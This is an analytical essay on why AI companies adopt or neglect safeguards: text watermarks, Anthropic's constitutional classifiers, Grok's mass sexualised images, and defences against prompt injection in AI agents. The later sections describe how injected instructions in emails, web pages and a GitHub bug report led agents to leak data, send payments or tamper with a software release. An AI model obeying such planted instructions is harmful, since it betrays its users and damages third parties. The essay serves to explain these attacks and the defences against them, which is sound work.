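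OpenAI's other concern was the total number of false positives. Even at the 2023 paper's strict threshold, a detector that checked ten million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 300 of them. A figure such as "99.9% effective" does not help much in estimating this total, because it omits both the passage length and the false positive rate.

OpenAI published better figures in October 2026 for a watermark it calls textGrain, which may or may not be the method from 2024. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, on text about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words each). OpenAI had set the detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked passages. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, and detection fell to 17% after editing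 changed a quarter of the words.

If a university ran this detector on 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, 20 of them written by ChatGPT, the detector would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980. About a third of the accused students would be innocent. A higher threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more of the ChatGPT essays. OpenAI's doubts in 2024 were therefore reasonable, at least about using a watermark as proof against an individual.

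### Google's live trial

Google deployed its watermark despite facing the same technical limits. Google DeepMind described the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. It belongs to the same family as Aaronson's proposal. To test whether the watermark made answers worse, the researchers used a watermarked model for part of the traffic of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unmarked model. They found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic, which now uses a version of the method, cites both results and says its own tests agree.

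Thumbs-up ratings are a poor guide to sycophancy, but they suit this trial better because readers can tell right away whether an answer is clumsy or unclear.

Google's trial did not settle the commercial question that OpenAI's survey raised. The trial measured whether watermarked text was worse, while the survey asked what users would do if they knew about the watermark and could switch to a rival without one. Users can be happy with an answer and still not want others to find out where it came from.

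### The marking rules of 2026

The European Union's AI Act made text watermarking close to mandatory. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The requirement applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the amended act was in force by late July.

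Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Deployers have their own duties to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the law firm Cobalt. Nobody has to mark material that was already in circulation before August.

The European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies show that they comply. Signatories agree to combine digitally signed metadata, a label attached to a file, with imperceptible watermarks (Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026)). Metadata works for images, but plain text loses it when someone copies and pastes the words, so the watermark matters more for text.

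California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers images, video and audio from large providers but not text, so it gives a company no reason to watermark an essay. The state's legislators later moved the act's starting date to 2 August 2026.

Google responded to the European rule by signing the code on 24 July, but said that further rules could harm Europe's competitiveness, Search Engine Journal reports. Google already marked text from the Gemini app and website. Anthropic also signed in July and decided to mark Claude's text worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks.

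On 5 October, OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks and let business customers elsewhere switch the watermark on. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector. OpenAI said in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was acting "to comply with the EU AI Act".

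Arconic similarly made the safer panel standard in France but not in Britain. Much less is at stake with a watermark, but OpenAI's customers outside the EU will also get it only if they choose it.

### How Claude's users reacted

After Anthropic announced its watermark, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's interviews with four of them. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried that the mark would appear on original writing that Claude had only translated or checked for spelling, and moved to other companies' products, including xAI's Grok.

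Part of this worry is justified. Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Proofreading leaves much less of a trace, since most of the words are still the writer's. A detected watermark shows only that Claude probably handled the text, but a university with a strict rule might not distinguish that from Claude having written it.

The technology writer John Gruber (2026) argues in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that tools should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. Google's trial is a fairly good answer to the claim that readers would notice a loss, but it does not answer Gruber's objection on principle to any loss, even one too small to measure.

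Only days after the announcement, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations. The figures behind that statement are not public, but a departure on the scale that OpenAI's survey suggested should have been visible quickly. People often tell a survey that they will give up a product and then keep using it.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A watermark helps people identify text after a model has written it. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to stop the model from providing certain text, chiefly serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

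The name comes from the way Anthropic trains them. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes which requests and answers are acceptable. The rules should allow a question about how vaccines work, for example, but not a request for help in making a disease more dangerous. A language model then writes many examples of acceptable and unacceptable conversations, and the classifiers learn to tell them apart. One classifier checks the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. If the researchers discover a gap, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

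*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the method with thousands of hours of red-teaming. The red-teamers mainly looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that gets a model to answer many forbidden questions. Graders compared each answer with a list of topics that a useful answer would cover, and counted it as a failure of the safeguard only if it covered enough of them. Counting refusals alone could have made the safeguard look worse than it was, because a model may appear to go along with a dangerous request and still produce nothing useful.

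*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version from Anthropic that needs less compute. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, monitors every exchange while the model is writing. A larger classifier provides a second check. The researchers made it by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Using two stages can save money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the large classifier on every exchange would add 20% to the cost of the service, and that running the probe on every exchange adds 1%. If the probe sends only one exchange in 20 to the large classifier, the total extra cost is 1% plus a twentieth of 20%, or 2%. The probe can be oversensitive, because the large classifier can clear harmless exchanges that the probe flags by mistake. But a dangerous exchange that the probe misses never reaches the large classifier, so the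 saving is only worthwhile if the probe misses very few of them.

The production version used less computing power than any other system in the comparison and was the hardest to defeat. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. This is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that every attack failed. An attacker might need the answer to only one question, and a future attacker may have more time than the testers did.

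The new system refused 0.05% of requests in Anthropic's real traffic, or one in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake was even smaller as a fraction of traffic. A service with ten million requests a day would still refuse about 5,000 of them, and the mistakes probably fall mostly on people such as biology students and medical researchers.

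Anthropic started using constitutional classifiers without waiting for this more efficient version. The company had promised in its safety framework to add stronger protections to any model that might give serious help to someone trying to make such weapons. In May 2025 it could not rule this out for its new model, Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with those protections, including the classifiers.

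### Do companies adopt only cheap safeguards?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, among others, argues that competition limits what even careful companies will do. If AI is advancing fast, a company that stops for years to make sure its models are safe will fall behind its rivals. Greenblatt therefore expects companies to accept only short delays and to spend a small or moderate share of their resources directly on safety. He also thinks a relatively responsible company may do more good by staying competitive, because it can then help reduce the risks that others create.

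The argument is about AI much more powerful than today's and safeguards far more expensive than a watermark. Two existing safeguards can show whether companies already choose safeguards by cost, but not whether the argument is right about that future.

If cost means running costs, the argument implies that text watermarks should have been deployed before classifiers. Anthropic reports that its watermark barely affects speed and doesn't change the model's price. Classifiers use extra computing power on every conversation and turn some users away. Yet Anthropic began using classifiers in May 2025 and watermarked Claude's text only after the EU required it in 2026. OpenAI also left a nearly free safeguard unused for at least two years.

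The argument is stronger if cost includes lost customers. Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use a watermarked product less if a rival had no watermark. Anthropic's improved classifiers refuse one request in 2,000, and some of those requests come from people the company does not want to serve. A stated intention is not comparable with a refusal rate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the watermark looked like the bigger threat to sales. This reasoning could be circular, because almost any missing safeguard will look expensive in hindsight. The watermark is a fair test only because OpenAI had asked about the cost before it decided.

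Fear of losing users cannot be the whole explanation, since Google also had competitors and still watermarked Gemini's text before any law required it. Google may have worried less about losing users because it earns most of its money from other products, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced its decision.

OpenAI's explanation was that the benefit was doubtful, and independent writers share some of its doubts. The US think tank Brookings considers it realistic to identify most text from popular models, but expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. *Provenance, Not Proof*, from the United Nations University, makes a similar point about Claude's watermark and describes the policy as narrower than much of the press coverage suggested. A watermark can catch a student who pastes in an unedited answer, but is much less likely to catch an organised propaganda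 campaign.

But in early 2024, OpenAI began attaching metadata to images from ChatGPT, while acknowledging that people could remove it. If removable metadata was worth adding to images, the possibility of evasion was not enough to rule out a watermark for text. The concerns about false accusations and non-native speakers are harder to dismiss, because missing image metadata does not lead to accusations against anyone.

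Prior commitments explain Anthropic's classifiers better than low cost does. Under its own framework, the company had to add the classifiers, delay Claude Opus 4, or break a public promise. Adding them let Anthropic release a valuable product on time, which made them worth paying for. Greenblatt's argument is consistent with this, since the company avoided a long delay. It also suggests that a commitment works best when a usable safeguard already exists, and that it may come under much more pressure when keeping it would mean a long wait.

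Anthropic had made no comparable promise about text watermarks. When the EU imposed an obligation, the company added them to one model after another.

Engineering difficulties explain some of the delay, but probably only months of it. Anthropic had to add the watermark to older models and to versions that customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six of the older models, the watermark may not work reliably when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Some of these problems remained in December 2026. But Google had run its watermark on live traffic by 2024, and OpenAI already had a method that it described as highly accurate.

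The most plausible explanation for OpenAI's long delay is both commercial risk and honest doubt. The European rule helps to separate the two. In October 2026 the company still thought that text watermarking had serious limitations, and it published figures showing them, but it began to introduce the watermark in the EU anyway. Its doubts alone were therefore not enough to keep the watermark out of ChatGPT once it had a legal reason to add it. The doubts may still have been sincere, since companies obey laws they disagree with.

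The watermark is only a partial example of a known technique going unused. OpenAI had a version that worked on long, unedited passages but did not deploy it. In 2024, the evidence that it could catch careless copying was good enough, but the evidence that it could stop determined deception was much weaker. Deploying it would also have harmed some innocent writers, which is a better reason for caution than lost sales.

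### How a shared rule changes the decision

Suppose two AI companies have sales of 100 each, and a tenth of a company's customers will switch if it has a watermark and its rival does not. A tenth is about a third of the share of people who told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less. The table shows one company's sales, ignoring the small cost of running the watermark.

| | Rival has no watermark | Rival has a watermark |
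|---|---|---|
| Company has no watermark | 100 | 110 |
| Company has a watermark | 90 | 100 |

Whatever the rival does, the company sells more without a watermark. The rival faces the same choice, so both leave it out, even if both managers think watermarks are a good idea. If they agreed to adopt it together, each would still have sales of 100, but a company that went first would risk losing sales.

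A rule that binds both companies removes the reason to hold back, as long as breaking it costs more than it earns. In this example, a company that ignored a worldwide rule while its rival obeyed would gain 10, but a fine of 3% of its turnover would cost it only about 3.3. If the rule applied only in Europe, and a fifth of each company's sales were there, ignoring it would gain the company just 2, while the EU could base the fine on worldwide turnover and take about 3. That fine is large enough, but only if the regulator is likely to detect the breach and impose something close to the maximum.

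Where the rule applies also helps explain what the companies did. OpenAI limited its default watermark to the EU, so it took on the duty mainly where its rivals have it too. Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere, so in the United States it competes with a ChatGPT that has no default watermark. That puts Anthropic in the bottom-left box of the table, at least outside the EU. If Anthropic continues to see no rise in cancellations, the commercial risk that worried OpenAI's users and perhaps its managers was smaller than the survey suggested.

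A shared rule makes watermarks more useful as well as easier for companies to adopt. If only ChatGPT marks its text, a student who wants to cheat can use another chatbot, but switching between the popular chatbots doesn't help if they all mark their text. Classifiers have a similar weakness, because someone Claude refuses can try a model with weaker protection.

More watermarks also mean more detectors, since each company has its own key. A teacher who runs an essay through five detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, has about a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest student (1 − 0.99⁵, if the errors are independent). Google says it is partnering with Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and others on watermarks that work across systems, which might eventually reduce the number of separate checks.

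The rule also works better for some models than for others. A company can enforce a watermark on its own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the software that picks the words and may be able to switch the watermark off. Rewriting the text also weakens the watermark, no matter how many companies comply.

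## Grok's sexualised images: available protections left out

OpenAI could point to real technical weaknesses in text watermarks, but developers have less excuse when their image tools make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. In the second Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the science of child safety and image-based abuse as "comparatively mature". They think the main constraints are standardisation, adoption, and how easily people can remove safeguards from a system.

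Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an estimated three million sexualised images on xAI's social network, X, over eleven days around New Year 2026.

### How an image tool can block this abuse

"Nudification" means using AI to remove the clothes from a person in a photograph. Developers can start by filtering sexual and abusive pictures out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release. Filtering does not protect completely, because a model that has learned separately what children and naked adults look like may be able to combine the two.

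Developers can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or tell it to refuse them in the system prompt. System prompt instructions are quick to change but hard to rely on. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about their effects. They also note that companies often rewrite the instructions as an improvised fix after something goes wrong. The review covered text models, so it is only indirect evidence about image tools.

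A classifier can inspect the finished picture before anyone sees it. This helps when a user has found an innocent-sounding way to ask for a sexual image.

The bluntest measure is to stop users from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Software can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed to the edit, so the rule applies regardless of consent. The drawback is that the tool will also refuse users who want to see how they would look in a swimsuit.

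### Three million images in eleven days

xAI launched Grok's image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph, and Grok posted the result for everyone to see. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, their report for the New York Times, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the next nine days. That was about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

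Two research groups, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics, also estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center studies online abuse, and Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on X. Computer Weekly reported AI Forensics' results.

| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
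| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 random images from 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual poses, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53%, of which 81% showed people presenting as women |

The percentages differ partly because the definitions differ. An ordinary beach photograph could count as sexualised under the Center's definition, so its total probably includes some harmless pictures. The newspaper's narrower count was still 1.8 million. None of the three could establish how many of the people pictured had consented.

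The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents about 230 of the 4.6 million that Grok made in that period, so Grok made an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children. Because the sample contained so few cases, the true number could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center judged every age correctly.

The newspaper used two AI models to sort its images, and its staff then checked a selection by hand. Links in the article suggest that the models were Grounding DINO, a free object-detection model, and OpenAI's moderation tool. If journalists could sort half a million of Grok's images this way, xAI could have screened them before Grok posted them, without any new science. A live filter would have to work faster, though, and its mistakes would annoy users, whereas the journalists needed only a fair overall count.

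### What X restricted and what still got through

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain features. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still ask Grok to undress people. Critics called this "monetizing abuse", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block applied to all users, but only in places where such images were illegal. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still putting women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block seems to have targeted particular garments, and a classifier that checked the finished image might have caught more. X also did not apply the block to Grok's separate app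 and website, so users could still make sexual images there in private.

X was slow to remove the pictures Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X took a post down, anyone with the direct URL could still open the image.

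Later evidence suggests that the restrictions remained incomplete. At a hearing in Amsterdam in March, Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, showed how Grok could make nude images of children and turn photographs of clothed women into topless pictures (IO+, *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes*). The judge accepted that X had done some work on the problem but thought it unclear whether the changes were effective (The Record, *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*).

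In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI images still on Grok's platform. Some of the images could have been old, so the finding is better evidence of poor clean-up than of new abuse.

### How xAI and X defended themselves

X first blamed users. In early January its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. X later said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk dismissed British threats to ban the service as "any excuse for censorship".

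At the Amsterdam hearing, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not face penalties for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). No filter catches everything, but one that missed one sexualised image in ten would have let through about 300,000 instead of three million. The users who asked for these images share the blame, but Grok created them and published them from its own account, rather than just hosting what other people had made.

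A US lawsuit alleges that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". If the plaintiffs can show that rival image tools refused the same requests in December 2025, xAI will find it much harder to argue that the abuse was unavoidable. They would need evidence of how those tools worked at the time, because companies often change their filters.

The companies had reason to foresee the danger. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and X had published three annual reports under it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform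 as a "low risk item". At Grenfell, Exova similarly never finished its analysis of the external walls and argued that they were not part of its job.

Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

This does not prove that a manager considered and rejected a particular safeguard before the launch. The evidence is much stronger from 5 January, when Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, wrote to X asking what it was doing to protect users. X left image editing open to everybody for three more days and took nine days to announce the block on revealing edits. During that time its managers knew about the abuse and had a measure that the company proved able to introduce within days. At least for that period, restricting the edits meets all four conditions for a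 known but unused safety technique.

Why X waited is less clear. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement without mentioning the images. Vergnolle believes the companies removed the guardrails or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. The prosecutors would need evidence of intent beyond a rise in traffic.

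### Enforcement after the harm

The first binding court order came on 26 March 2026, 87 days after the editing feature launched. Offlimits had gone to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) calls the order the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such content. A few governments had acted sooner. *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (OECD, 2026) reports that Malaysia banned Grok in January and that some countries lifted their bans after new safety measures.

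The Amsterdam court prohibited Grok from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent and from producing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could use it to make such images, the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order has worldwide effect because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, and so cannot apply the protection only to Dutch residents.

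Each company that disobeys the order owes €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, so the penalty would stop growing after 100 days.

Ofcom can impose far larger penalties but has not yet done so. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to have X blocked in Britain. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Among other things, it is examining whether X reassessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

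In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. At the start of December, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. The investigation has still had some effect, because Ofcom discovered an unrelated fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography, and X fixed it immediately.

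In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

Authorities in the United States had begun investigating by January. Lawsuits there also accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material, an allegation that was still unproven in December.

The European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act when a new EU ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December. The ban covers products designed for nudification and those sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) lists refusal training, content classification and abuse detection among the expected measures. Companies that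 break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) describes testing ten sites with Benjamin Shultz, using a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites mostly relied on a box that users tick to say they have consent.

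The first day is too early to judge a ban, and the test does not prove that the sites would undress a real person. Testing that directly would mean uploading real people's photographs, so Mantzarlis suggests a legally protected scheme in which volunteers donate pictures. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Better safeguards in Grok would not affect sites like these.

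### One owner for the model and the platform

At Grenfell, several firms shared responsibility for the cladding, and each assumed another had checked it. xAI both made Grok and owned X, so it controlled the model, the account that posted the pictures and the removal of posts. It could add a filter without another company's agreement, which helps explain how quickly it introduced restrictions once it decided to. But having one owner did not change the fact that the company gained from the extra traffic while the women and children in the pictures bore the harm.

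A single owner can also leave gaps in protection between its companies and products. X assessed the risks of its platform but left out the chatbot built into it, and its January restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website. The Dutch order names three companies, but Ofcom's case concerns only X Internet Unlimited Company and the X platform, so a ruling against X would not automatically change what people can do with Grok elsewhere.

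## AI agents and prompt injection: defences divided among many companies

xAI owned both Grok and the network that published its pictures. Few companies that sell AI agents control that much. An agent is an AI system that uses outside tools, such as a browser, an email account or a company database, to carry out tasks for somebody. It often combines one company's model with another company's software, calls on services from several more, and works inside a business that built none of them.

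Prompt injection can make such an agent act against its user's interests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of a stranger's email that contains hidden instructions. The user's email agent reads it, collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. The attack requires no mistake by the user, who may never see the instructions.

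Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it processes as a single sequence of tokens, so it can follow instructions contained in that text. As Rijo explains in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026), nothing in the sequence marks any part of it as the developer's instructions.

Attackers already use prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, all by exploiting the same underlying flaw.

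### Who controls which part

An agent usually involves three parties besides the model developer and the deployer. An agent builder writes the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Tool providers run the services the agent uses, and the user gives the agent tasks and permissions.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent and runs it on its own virtual computers. HubSpot, which sells business software, instead builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, points out that such a platform cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and that the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

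A service in the chain can itself send the unwanted instructions. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to fight abuse of its service.

A companion report to the second Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Because no single party controls the whole system, it lists separate tasks for agent builders and deployers under each principle, and for cloud platforms under four of them. This division is realistic, but it can leave each company relying on the others, as the firms at Grenfell did over the cladding.

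The companion report is clearer about sandboxing, which it assigns to whoever controls the product. The builder should isolate the agent if the product is its own, and otherwise the deployer and its cloud platform should. This is only guidance, so it does not make anyone legally answerable for the whole system in the way that an accountable person is for safety risks in an English high-rise.

### Four established defences

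Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. An agent that summarises emails needs to read them but not to send any. The Forum's brief recommends checking for what security specialists call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and a way to send information out. The email attack needs all three, so removing any one stops it.

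Sandboxing confines the agent to a closed-off environment. Anthropic's engineers argue that a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections, since a hijacked agent can use unrestricted access to one to escape limits on the other. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has network access off by default and can edit files only in its current workspace, according to the companion report.

Developers also try to separate untrusted text from commands. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes "spotlighting", which alters outside text so that it cannot pass for an instruction, and StruQ, which puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains a model to follow only the instructions, though a trained model can still make mistakes. A stricter design called CaMeL converts the user's request into a program. Separate software then tracks where each piece of data came from and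 blocks actions that break its rules. For example, an email could supply a date for the program to use but could not add a step to the program.

With human confirmation, the agent stops and asks before it does something serious or irreversible, such as making a payment.

| Defence | Who can install it | Who bears the inconvenience | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent builder creates the permission settings, and the deployer or user chooses them. | Deployers have to maintain the settings, and users find that the agent cannot do some jobs. | Users, and everyone whose data the agent could reach |
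| Sandboxing | The agent builder, or the deployer with its cloud platform | Whoever runs the sandbox pays for it, and users have to move files in and out. | The owners of the computer and of connected systems |
| Separating text from commands | The model developer through training, and the agent builder through the surrounding software | Both pay for the work, and users suffer when the agent ignores harmless text. | Users of every product built on the model |
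| Human confirmation | The agent builder adds the checkpoints, and the deployer often decides when they apply. | The user has to stop and read each request. | The user, and anyone the action would affect |

The people who send confidential emails to a company benefit if its email agent has narrow permissions, but they have no say in the settings. The deployer's staff have to set those permissions, and they mostly notice the delay. Huawei Cloud cautioned deployers of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

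### Why a 1% failure rate is still too high

Suppose a developer trains a model so well that only 1% of injection attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

If the developer cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds drops to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is back to 63%. An attacker can send 1,000 emails at almost no cost.

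Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance may be higher or lower than 63%. If an attacker sends a hundred copies of a message that failed once, all of them may fail. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more than 1% of the time on later tries.

Limits outside the model reduce what a successful injection can do. If the email agent can write only to approved addresses, a hijacked model cannot send the inbox to a stranger. Even an imperfect limit helps. If each injection has a 1% chance of fooling the model, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts causes harm is 63%. A limit that stops nine in ten of the injections that fool the model lowers this to about 10%, the same effect as making the model ten times more resistant. The deployer can often add such a limit without the model developer's help.

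The model's own resistance still matters with these limits in place, because an agent needs some access to be useful and an attacker may be able to misuse even that access. For example, an agent allowed to write only to colleagues could still send them false information.

### What agent products disclose

Buyers can learn little about these defences. The latest edition of the Index, from 2025, covers agents available at the end of that year. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for 45 facts about each agent, including eight about safety. They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Information was missing for 66% of safety entries for agents sold to businesses and 44% for chat-based agents.

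Of the 30 agents reviewed, nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation, and seven had documented defences against prompt injection. Nine had no documented guardrails. Seven of the 13 business agents let customers set up guardrails, but their documents did not describe any sandboxing. A customer who doesn't set up the guardrails may therefore have little protection.

Developers published agent-specific safety reports for only four products. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, who led the work, said many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent itself. Testing the model alone cannot show what happens once a builder connects it to a company's email and files. In the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey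 and colleagues (2025) had already found plenty of public information about what agents could do but little about their safety.

The Index measures what companies disclose about their agents' protections. The researchers did not attack the agents, and a company may have a good sandbox that it never describes in public. At least nine agents therefore had some isolation, and the true number could be much higher. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

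A second survey, the AI Risk Quadrant, scored 100 agents in the second quarter of 2026 on how exposed they were, how much damage they could do and how well their controls worked. Only 11% met its security standard, and nearly all were set up in a way that could let a single hostile document take them over, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026).

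Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* states that sandboxing cuts an agent's remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. Because the survey scores products, this figure is weaker evidence than a count of successful attacks would be. Adversa AI is also a security company, with a commercial interest in alarming results.

### How an attacker hijacked Cline's bug-report agent

Cline makes a popular coding agent. It used a separate agent, powered by Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports that people posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly warned that somebody could hijack the sorting agent through a bug report and then tamper with Cline's software releases. Eight days later an unknown person exploited the flaw, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

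The attacker released an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw without asking. It stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts downloads at roughly 4,000. Cline said the release delivered no malicious code, but the attacker could have chosen a much more harmful program.

Several parties had some control over what happened:

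- **Cline, the deployer,** had the most. It let the sorting agent run commands and edit files, and allowed any GitHub user to set it off by posting a report, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Sorting reports probably required much less access.
- **Anthropic** supplied the model and the software connecting it to GitHub. A more resistant model might have ignored the hidden instructions, but Cline chose the permissions.
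- **GitHub** ran the automated jobs. The attacker got from the sorting agent to Cline's publishing credentials by tampering with a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse. Stricter separation between the jobs could have blocked that route.
- **npm**, the service that distributes the software, accepted the release because it came with a valid token, a kind of digital key.
- **Users** could do little, since they had downloaded the program from its usual source.

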